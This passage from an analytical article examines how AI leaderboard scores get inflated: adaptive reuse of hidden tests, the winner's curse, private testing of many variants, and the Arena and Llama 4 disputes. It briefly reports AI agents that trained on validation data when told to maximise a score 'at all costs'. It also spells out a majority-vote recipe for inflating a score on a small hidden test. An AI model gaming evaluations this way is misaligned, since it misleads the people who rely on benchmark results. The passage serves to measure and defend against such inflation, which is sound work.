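One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who pay attention only to clear improvements over their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to their own scores, even if the leaderboard shows every decimal.

Mania and colleagues point to the similarity between models. They measured how often each pair of 66 image classifiers agreed, meaning that both were right or both were wrong about an image. If the models had made their errors independently, they would have agreed on 62% of images, but they agreed on 85%. When a new model gets nearly the same images right as an old one, testing it adds little risk of a new lucky score. With 50,000 test images, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models before the chance that any score is off by more than one point exceeds 5%. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number.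 This calculation assumes that people chose the models without looking at the scores, although the paper also proves a version for models chosen in response to earlier scores.

Another possibility is that successful recipes are simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents, which can be started afresh with no memory of earlier scores. One agent spent up to several hundred rounds improving a model, seeing only its score on hidden questions. Another summarised the winning recipe in at most 32 tokens, too few to record the peculiarities of thousands of test questions. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from that summary and the training data. At 38 of 41 points where the first agent had set a new best, the rebuilt model came within 5% of it or did better.

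Bertran and colleagues also replaced the scores with a single bit showing whether the agent had beaten its previous best. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. This suggests that organisers could use a stricter version of the Ladder with little harm to entrants' results. In a run of 50 entries with seven improvements, only about 14 million feedback histories are possible, or about 24 bits of information.

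The same agents could overfit badly. When the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs", 38 of 102 new best results were more than 10% better on those examples than on fresh ones. Some agents had trained on the validation data. Score-only access protected the test partly because the agents weren't trying to exploit it. Their normal instructions were to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them.

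Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the harm from ordinary tuning. They trained 36,000 models on five small benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings, then compared the one that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test itself. Choosing on the test raised the reported score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same model. Choosing on the test never changed the winner of a ranking, and it swapped at most one pair of neighbours.

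Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they say so. That seems too generous for a public leaderboard. Their rankings held up because every model got the same 30 attempts, whereas one leaderboard entrant may make three attempts and another 3,000. They also picked settings at random, and they acknowledge that a search guided by earlier scores could overfit more.

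### Leaderboards with several scores

Most of this reassurance comes from leaderboards with a single ranking. Language-model leaderboards often show separate scores for mathematics, coding and other tasks, and some let users choose how much each counts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this can make a hidden test much easier to exploit.

They consider a leaderboard with d criteria. After each entry, a user picks a weight for every criterion, with the weights adding up to one, and the leaderboard reports the best weighted score so far. It counts as valid if, with high probability, every score it reports over k entries is close to the true value. They then ask how many test questions the best possible mechanism would need. For a fixed accuracy, the answer is

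n proportional to log k, if d is fixed

n proportional to √k, if d is at least a constant times log k

If k is the number of entries, going from a thousand to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Between these two cases, the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A carefully designed mechanism would need a number of questions proportional to √k, while a leaderboard that published exact scores could need a number proportional to k.

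The Ladder depends on new bests being rare, but using several criteria makes them common. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 10 in coding, B scores 60 in both, and C scores 10 and 90. If both subjects count equally, their averages are 50, 60 and 50, so C sets no record. But C is the best so far for a user who cares only about coding, so the leaderboard has to reveal something about its score. With more criteria, exponentially many entries can each be the best for some user. Hiding the scores and naming only the leader does not solve the problem, because an attacker can work out a score from a series of comparisons.

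The requirement depends on the range of weightings on offer. If users can rank models by only one criterion at a time, the requirement reaches √k only when the number of criteria is on the order of k, rather than log k. Allouah and Duchi also propose a Frontier Ladder, which updates only when an entry is clearly better under some permitted weighting and adds random noise to what it publishes.

The researchers simulated attacks on stored results from four language-model benchmarks to see whether real data is vulnerable. The attacker used two existing models to build thousands of routers, programs that send each question to one model or the other at random, then combined the promising routers by majority vote. A false winner is a final router that ranks first on the questions used for feedback but not on fresh ones. The table gives the share of 250 trials that produced a false winner under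 two kinds of feedback. The attacker saw either the task scores of any router that no earlier entry had beaten on every task, or only the average score of a router that set a new best.

| Benchmark | Routers submitted | False winners, task scores shown | False winners, only new best averages shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
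| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |

No final router ranked first on the fresh questions in any trial. Publishing only the average often left the simulated leaderboard vulnerable too, because it published every new best score, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% with averages alone but only to 66.8% with task scores. They do not establish how often this problem arises in ordinary development. A developer trying to build a good model would not submit 32,768 random routers, and the real Open LLM Leaderboard could hardly have processed that many, because it ran every model itself.

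### When the attack is a practical worry

If the test is small, an attacker can inflate a score with about a hundred entries. Suppose two coding systems each solve 450 of 500 hidden tasks. They both solve the same 420, and each solves 30 that the other fails. An entrant submits 100 mixtures, each of which picks one of the two systems at random for every task. The entrant keeps the mixtures that solve more than 450 tasks, then builds a final entry that uses, for each task, the system most of them picked. This picks the right system for about 47 of the 60 tasks on which the two differ. The score rises from 90% to 93.4%, although the final entry would still solve only 90% of new tasks. The gain is 17 tasks, and three can separate first place from second on this type of leaderboard. With 10,000 tasks and the same proportions, a hundred entries would raise the score by only about 0.8 percentage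 points.

The risk is greatest on a leaderboard that has a few hundred questions, exact scores, no private set and a high limit on entries. The limit also has to apply to people rather than accounts, since someone with ten accounts gets ten times as many scores. The effort involved used to discourage this kind of attack, but coding agents can now easily write and submit a hundred variants.

Organisers who can read the code would probably notice a hundred random mixtures of the same two systems. The mixtures would be much harder to detect if entrants submitted only predictions or API access, because entrants could then mix the systems without the organisers seeing how.

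## Sampling luck and undisclosed variants

A leader's score can be too high even if nobody has attacked the test or adapted to it. Suppose 20 teams each enter one model, all the models are equally good, and the organiser scores each one once on hidden questions. Each team's score is right on average, but the top score is too high on average because it is selected for being high (the winner's curse).

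A developer can produce the same effect alone by training 20 variants of a model, getting a score for each and publishing only the best. The calculation is identical, but outsiders see one score instead of 20, so they can't tell how much of it is due to luck.

Adaptive reuse can inflate a score more than picking the best of many submissions, because the entrant uses their scores to build a new one. In the majority-vote attack with 400 random lists and 4,000 questions, the best single list would score only about 52.3%, against 57% for the majority vote.

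Hiding the questions prevents neither the winner's curse nor the publication of a lucky variant, because both can happen without anyone knowing the questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that the winner's curse remains even if a fixed set of uncontaminated models takes a held-out test once. The Ladder doesn't remove the winner's curse either, because it still publishes a lucky best score if the improvement is large enough.

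Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study adaptive reuse in prompt tuning, where a program writes instructions for a model, scores them on benchmark questions and revises the best ones. The winning instructions' score on those questions tends to be higher than it would be on new ones. To estimate performance on new questions, the researchers freeze a shortlist of instructions when the search ends and randomly split a separate pool of questions in two. They use one part to weight the shortlisted instructions and the other to score them, then average the results over many such splits.

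Separating selection from scoring is sound, but the weights in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments hardly favour the best candidate. A candidate that scores 75% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 70%. The result is close to an average for the whole shortlist, and they acknowledge that it may differ from the performance of the candidate the search returned.

### The best of 27 equal variants

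Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release, as Yang and Chen (2026) recount in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* If 27 variants have the same true score and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the best measured score will be, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the true score.

This number grows slowly with the number of variants, k. For large k, formulas in Kabluchko, Litvak and Zaporozhets (2015), *Mean width of regular polytopes and expected maxima of correlated Gaussian variables*, give

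expected maximum ≈ √(2 ln k) − [½ ln(ln k) + ln(2√π) − 0.577] / √(2 ln k)

For 27 variants this comes to 2.07, slightly above the exact value. The first term alone, √(2 ln k), is 2.57, which is an upper limit however the errors are correlated. With 100 variants the expected maximum is still only about 2.5.

Variants of one model will usually do well or badly on many of the same questions, so their errors are correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, each variant's error can be split into a shared part and a part of its own:

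error of variant v = SE × (√ρ × F + √(1 − ρ) × ε_v)

F is the same for all the variants, so choosing the best one gains nothing from it. Only the individual parts, ε_v, give the developer something to choose between. The expected overstatement is therefore

SE × √(1 − ρ) × expected maximum of k independent errors

On a test with 500 tasks, the score of a model that would solve 80% of all such tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The table shows how far, in percentage points, the best variant's score would overstate its true level on average.

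| Variants tested | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

With 27 independent variants, the developer would gain about 18 tasks by luck. If the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.9, the gain would still be between five and six tasks, more than the three-task gap between the two leaders of SWE-bench Verified in September 2026. At those leaders' scores, around 97%, a developer with 27 independent variants would still gain about 1.5 percentage points.

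Real variants differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer brings some real improvement as well as luck. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with independent results on 500 tasks. When the models' true scores were 50.0% and 50.5%, the winner's measured score averaged 51.5%, while its true score averaged 50.3%. The worse model won 43% of the time. When the true scores were ten points apart, the better model nearly always won, and its measured score overstated its true score by less than a hundredth of a point on average.

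### Estimating the winner's curse from published results

If a leaderboard publishes which tasks each model solved, outsiders can estimate how much its top score owes to luck. Xu and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified as it stood in February 2026, with 173 entries. They used a bootstrap, which treats the tasks on the test as if they were the whole supply of possible tasks and draws imaginary tests from them. Their data form a table with one row per task and one column per model. The procedure has six steps:

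1. Draw 268 of the 500 rows at random, allowing repeats. Keep each row whole, so that all the models face the same tasks.
2. Score and rank the models on this imaginary test.
3. Take the model in first place, and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the imaginary test.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.
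6. Subtract the result from the real first-place score.

Step 3 uses the score on all 500 tasks as the true score, so any amount by which the imaginary winner's score exceeds it is luck. Repeating the calculation for second place and each lower place gives a correction for each position, regardless of which model holds it.

The number 268 is 500 to the power 0.9, rounded down. The usual bootstrap draws 500 rows, but it handles close competitors badly. Two equally good models will have slightly different scores on the real test, and the bootstrap treats that difference as a difference in ability. Drawing fewer rows adds noise, so close models swap places more often, as they would on new tests. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, drawing fewer rows removed 85% of the average overstatement in the winner's score, compared with 68% for the usual bootstrap.

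Two entries shared first place in February with 79.2%. Both ran Claude 4.5 Opus inside different software. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points, which gives an adjusted score of 78.3%. (This averages the corrections for first and second place, because the leaders were tied. The correction for first place alone was 1.12 points.)

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, or four tasks. Seven of the 13 gains were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points of luck. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than that. This is a sensible rule of thumb but not a proper test, because each old record was probably inflated too, and the 0.9 points were estimated for the leaders of February 2026, not those of early 2025. Miller's task-by-task comparison would be a better way to check whether a particular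 gain was real.

### Rank intervals and tiers

The imaginary tests also show how secure each position is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%.

A rank interval is the range of positions a model took, leaving out the extremes. Xu and colleagues drop the best 10% and worst 10% of a model's ranks, so the interval covers at least 80% of them. Both leaders had an interval from 1st to 6th, and two entries tied for ninth had intervals from 5th to 21st.

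They then group the models into tiers. The top tier starts with the leader, and the next model joins if at least one rank lies in its interval and in the intervals of all the models already in the tier. A model that fails this condition starts a new tier. SWE-bench Verified had 15 tiers, and the top one had 13 entries, all with intervals that included sixth place.

The size of a tier depends on the width of the interval. The top tier grew to 15 entries with 90% intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. The intervals also come from hypothetical tests of 268 tasks, on which ranks vary more than they would on a new test of 500. The figure of 13 is therefore not a count of equally good systems.

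Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, at least two models shared the top tier. The table shows seven of the 14 benchmarks, including two from Tau2-Bench, which tests AI agents in customer service.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Adjusted (%) | Models in top tier |
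|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.83 | 77.29 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

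The largest corrections are for the tests with 50 tasks, but the leader's margin also matters. The telecom test has only 114 tasks, yet its leader was far enough ahead that luck had little effect on which model came first.

The expected overstatement from luck, like the standard error, shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate that a test like SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce it to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point.

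### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random. They ranked the models on one half, applied the correction, and compared the leader's score with its score on the other half, which had played no part in choosing the leader. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The errors were larger than on the real leaderboards because each ranking used only half the tasks.

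The correction worked unevenly. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the leader's score was 7.8 points too high, and the correction removed only 4.6 of those points. On the airline test, it overcorrected, leaving the score 1.6 points too low.

The correction also reduces the average overstatement much more than the typical error in a single score. In the simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the winner's average overstatement fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in a single winner's score, in either direction, fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. An adjusted score of 78.3% is therefore still uncertain by a point or two.

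The mathematical guarantee assumes that tasks are independent draws, that the set of models is fixed, and that models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues present the equal groups as an idealisation. The method can overcorrect when the leader is truly far ahead. In the simulation with two models ten points apart, it subtracted an average of 0.18 points from the winner's score, although the expected overstatement was close to zero.

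The size of the correction also depends on how many tasks are drawn. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, it rises from 1.12 points with 268 tasks to 1.91 with 12. Xu and colleagues fixed the larger number before looking at the results, and on all 14 benchmarks it gave the smallest correction of the six sizes they tried. Their published estimates are therefore cautious, at the low end of that range.

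Another difficulty is that SWE-bench Verified's tasks are grouped by project. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the correction for first place hardly changed, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. Some of that drop may instead be due to this version of the method using the noise level of a full 500-task test. With only 12 projects to resample, neither tier size is very reliable.

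The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks. It treats each model's recorded answers as fixed, although the same model might solve different tasks on a second run. It also can't remove inflation from contamination, adaptive reuse or unpublished variants. The bootstrap uses only the table of results, so it couldn't detect the inflation if each of the 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified had been the best of several private attempts.

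### How many hidden variants a lead can bear

An outsider who suspects private testing can't apply an ordinary correction without knowing how many variants the developer tested. Yang and Chen instead take a published lead and ask how many hidden variants the developer could have tried before the lead stopped being good evidence.

The test compares a provider's published model with a fixed public model from another provider (the comparator). The null hypothesis is that none of the provider's k variants is truly better than the comparator. If the published model's lead over the comparator is large enough to reject this, at least one of the variants is truly better, though not necessarily the published one.

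The null hypothesis allows the hidden variants to be much worse than the comparator, but poor variants are unlikely to produce a large lead by luck. Yang and Chen prove that the hardest case to rule out is the one where every variant is exactly as good as the comparator, and they calculate the probability of a large lead in that case. With scores measured in standard errors, it is

P(lead > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k]

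Here ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores, and G is the part of the lead that all the variants share, including the comparator's good or bad luck. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Once G is fixed, the variants' remaining errors are independent, so raising Φ to the power k gives the probability that no variant leads by more than m. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that at least one variant does.

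If the provider tested only one model, its lead would be significant at the 5% level when z, the lead divided by its standard error, exceeded 1.645. With 27 variants, the threshold rises to 2.90 under the standard Bonferroni correction, which assumes nothing about correlation. A threshold of 2.68 is enough if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.56 and each variant has a correlation of 0.5 with the comparator. If the correlation between variants is 0.86, 2.31 is enough. At 0.56, testing 27 variants gives the provider about the same chance of a lucky lead as testing 14 independent ones.

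Running the calculation backwards gives the largest number of hidden variants at which the lead would still be significant, for each minimum correlation between them. The top entry in the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a z of 2.61. Its lead would still be significant with up to 13 variants if the minimum correlation was 0.42, 17 if it was 0.56, and 165 if it was 0.86. These limits assume that the standard error and the correlation with the comparator are known. Both are estimates, and after allowing for that, Yang and Chen put the limits at 7, 8 and 30.

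None of this shows how many variants the provider tried. Public records give only a rough idea of what is normal. Organisations averaged six submissions each to the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 3.2% made at least 27, but those entries were public and may have been quite different models rather than variants of one.

The curve uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because an average could hide a variant that differs from the rest. If a developer has 20 near-copies of one model and one variant that behaves differently, the average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives the developer a separate chance of a lucky score.

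### Why the correlation must match the ranked score

When a leaderboard ranks models by an average of several tests, checking how far two variants get the same questions right across the whole leaderboard can give a badly wrong estimate of their correlation.

Yang and Chen trained five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They tested the variants on 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on the 1,319 word problems of GSM8K. With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between two variants was 0.90. It was only 0.46 for the plain average of the two test scores, which is how the leaderboard combines its tests.

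The two figures differ because they weight the tests differently. MMLU supplies over 90% of the questions, and the variants' results on it were closely correlated (0.94). But each test counts for half of the average score, and the GSM8K score is much noisier because it is based on 1,319 questions, compared with 14,042 for MMLU. GSM8K therefore accounted for 91% of the random variation in the average, and the variants' results on it had a correlation of only 0.40.

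In the best-of-27 calculation, the expected overstatement is 0.63 standard errors if the correlation is 0.90, and 1.47 if it is 0.46. An auditor who assumed 0.90 when the true correlation was 0.46 would allow for less than half of the expected overstatement.

The correlation of 0.46 assumes that a new version of the test would have new questions on the same subjects. When Yang and Chen also let the mix of MMLU subjects vary, the correlation rose to 0.92, because a change of subjects helps or hurts all the variants together. An auditor therefore has to decide what would count as another test of the same kind before measuring the correlation.

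The training method also affects this correlation. Across six sets of variants that Yang and Chen trained, the typical correlation of the ranked score ranged from 0.42 to 0.81. The highest value came from training on people's preferences between answers, which changed the model very little. Yang and Chen don't claim that any of these figures applies to a company's private variants.

On Chatbot Arena, the errors in different models' scores are probably close to independent, since the models don't all answer the same questions. Yang and Chen fitted scores to 135,632 public votes and found error correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for five pairs of models from the same provider. Their fit only approximates the site's method, but if the result holds, each private variant a provider tests there adds nearly as much chance of a lucky high score as it would if the errors were fully independent.

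### An audit of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied their test to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the results of 395 models on 28,659 questions from six tests. They examined 394 claims that a model was better than a neighbouring model from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead would not have been significant even if nobody had tested hidden variants. A typical lead was about a sixth of its standard error.

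Only three claims remained that a correction could affect. Two lost their support under the assumption of 27 hidden variants with a minimum correlation of 0.56. The third compared the published model with one so similar that the method didn't apply, although its z of 3.26 was high enough to pass the Bonferroni correction. On the leaderboard's second version, the top entry's lead failed the same test, but the fourth-placed entry's lead, with a z of 3.01, passed every form of the test.

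Private testing is therefore a secondary concern for most neighbouring models, because ordinary sampling error already makes their order uncertain. The count of 391 is weaker evidence about the leaderboard as a whole, because neighbours among 395 models will nearly always have similar scores. The same data could easily separate models a hundred places apart.

A lead that lacks statistical support also does not prove that two models are equal. Suppose one coding system is truly two points better than another, and their results differ on 60 of 500 tasks. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.5 points, and the better system's useful lead would pass the uncorrected threshold only about 36% of the time.

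The method also assumes that errors are roughly normal, which held up well when Yang and Chen checked it on five leading entries. It assumes too that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any scores. Using the first ten scores to design the next ten variants would be adaptive reuse, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The result always depends on a minimum correlation that nobody outside the company can measure. For the top entry on the first version, that correlation would have to be at least 0.85 for the lead to hold up after allowing for 27 variants, which is higher than the minimum in any of the 12 families of related models that Yang and Chen identified on that leaderboard.

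They suggest that organisers ask each entrant how many variants it tried and request a record showing that it chose them before getting any feedback. The number alone would be hard to verify. An organiser with enough fresh questions could avoid relying on that number by splitting them as Kaggle does and publishing only the private score of the variant the entrant chose.

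## Public access to the ranked model and the dispute over private testing

Researchers from Berkeley and several other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors write the questions, so new ones keep coming, and new votes arrive every day, which should make a lucky score fade. Arena faced two disputes in April 2025. In the first, a highly ranked model turned out to differ from the one the public could download. In the second, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of letting a few companies test many models in private and publish only the best score.

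### How votes become a score

Arena calls each comparison between two unnamed models a battle. Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be misleading, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which people also use to rate players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a strength, β_i, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

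Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, then converts them to a more readable scale:

score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

On this scale, the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

Leaving ties aside, a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of its battles, because 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is 0.64. A lead of 17 points gives only 52.4%. The gaps at the top are small. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model had a 58% win rate against the one in 20th place. By the same formula, that is a gap of about 56 points, or less than three points per place.

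Chance can easily move a score by more than that. For a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength, the standard error is about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

The scores also depend on choices that Arena makes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began in May 2026 to count votes from battles it had inserted into ordinary conversations with a single model. Visitors in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left. A model also had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias so that neither would count towards a model's strength.

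### The access condition and Llama 4 Maverick

Arena lists a model only if the public can use it. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules, a developer could meet this condition by publishing the model's weights, offering a public API or running a public service such as a chatbot app. The condition is meant to help people who choose a model by its rank, but it does so only if they get the same model that Arena tested. Outsiders can check this for an open-weight model by running it themselves, but not for a model behind an API. This is one attraction of contests limited to open-weight models.

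Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In the launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Meta reported a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of a model called Maverick. That score put this version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta had optimised it for conversation, and released a different version of Maverick for anyone to download.

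Meta's announcement included the words "experimental chat version", but someone who looked only at the ranking could easily have missed the distinction. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta said it had been experimenting. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for people to inspect. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Arena also promised to update its rules and added the public version of Maverick to the site.

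By April 12 the public version was in 32nd place, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder warned against giving the ranking much weight, because the score differences between models were often marginal. Still, luck probably doesn't explain a drop of 30 places. If Meta's 27 private variants had all been equally good, the best would have gained about 13 points by chance, assuming 3,000 votes each. Hays and colleagues' figure implies a much larger gap of 56 points between first and 20th place, although the spacing may have been different in 2025. The experimental version was probably better at pleasing Arena's voters, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different one.

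### Private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the end of the same month. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose own models compete on Arena, and they disclose that their experience of submitting models prompted the study. To count private variants, they ran a program that visited Arena from January to March 2025 and recorded 5,864 battles. It asked the unnamed models who they were and who had trained them. (Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ranking.)

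The program found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. It found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, and none from academic labs. Asking a model who made it isn't a reliable way to identify it. Some of Arena's own experimental systems responded that they were ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues recognised them only by their code names. The researchers could not identify 14 other models. But Arena did not dispute the count of 27 in its reply.

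Singh and colleagues called this private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few providers. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But it also said in that reply that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test several variants. This suggests that the published rules had not made that clear, so a small lab could reasonably have assumed it was allowed only one.

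Arena also disagreed with Singh and colleagues about how much a company could gain from private testing. A summary in their paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, which is hard to reconcile with the main text's figure of about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the simulation behind these figures used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%.

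Singh and colleagues answered in an appendix to a revised version of the paper, which considers two cases. In one, 50 variants are identical and each gets 3,000 votes, and they calculate a gain of about 18 points from luck. They used √(2 ln k), the upper limit on the average gain from testing k variants, measured in standard errors. The exact average for 50 variants is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, which is close to Arena's figure.

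In the other case, the variants differ in true strength, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The appendix puts the gain here at about 56 points. The exact average is again lower:

total spread = √(20² + 6.3²) = 21 points

expected gain = 2.25 × 21 = 47 points

Most of this gain is real. True differences account for 20²/21², or about 91%, of the variance in the measured scores, so on average 43 of the 47 points come from picking a variant that voters prefer, and only about four come from luck. If the company releases that variant, its users get nearly all of the measured improvement. Arena is therefore right that large gains have to come from better models, at least as its voters judge them. The argument fails if the company releases a different model, as Meta did with Maverick.

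Private testing can be unfair even when the scores are accurate. Testing 50 variants shows a company which one Arena's visitors like best, an advantage over a company that tests only one and has to guess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a simulation in which a provider with weaker models overtakes a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submits only one model.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. This doesn't answer the complaint that a company can keep the higher of two scores that differ only by noise. The researchers also submitted two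 different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. These intervals overlap too, but the gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so the higher-scoring version was probably better.

Arena also argues in its defence that new votes soon remove any effect of luck on the score. How soon depends on whether Arena keeps the votes from the private test. If it pools 3,000 of them with 3,000 new ones, half of the overstatement remains. If it discards them, the overstatement disappears immediately, but the score is noisier until enough new votes arrive.

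Arena also defended private testing on principle. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it wrote that if testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing." Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was less sure, because voters seem to like bulleted lists and answers of a certain length, which may have little to do with quality. He was also disappointed that Arena's first public responses did not address the selective publication of scores. He wanted a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants the company had tested and the scores of the others. This would take Arena very little effort and would let readers judge how much of the top score might be due to luck.

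### Unequal shares of the battles

Singh and colleagues also complained that Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. They estimated from the number of battles each model had appeared in that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models had received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licences had received 8.9%.

Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%, and accused the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the researchers' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

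Singh and colleagues also compared how often a model appeared on its busiest day. The highest rate was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, against 3.4% for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab. These figures come from small samples. OpenAI's is for GPT-4.5, which appeared in 34 of the 100 battles the program recorded on February 28, 2025, the day after the date in the model's name. Using the busiest day also tends to raise the figures for companies with many models, since they have more chances of an unusually high count. But a tenfold difference is too large to be due to chance, and Arena did not deny showing some models more often. It said it favours the best models, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

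Uneven sampling need not bias the scores, because Arena reweights the votes to correct for it, but a model that appears less often gets a less precise score. Uneven sampling has a bigger effect on which developers receive visitors' prompts. A company that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt sent to it. Under the policy at the time, a developer whose model ran on someone else's computers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from that model's battles. Private variants also collect prompts, and Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

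### Training on Arena's prompts

Having more prompts helps a developer only if it can use them to do better in later battles. Singh and colleagues looked at 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere's models had received through Arena. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by about a fifth on average. Arena's questions are therefore fresher than those of a fixed test, but a developer who has seen one month's prompts has a fair idea of what the next month's will be.

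They then measured the effect of training on such data. They fine-tuned three copies of a Cohere base model with seven billion parameters, using the same amount of data for each. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of that data, respectively. Each copy then answered the 500 questions of ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's developers had built from visitors' prompts, and GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. They also used MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, to check the copies' general knowledge.

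| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

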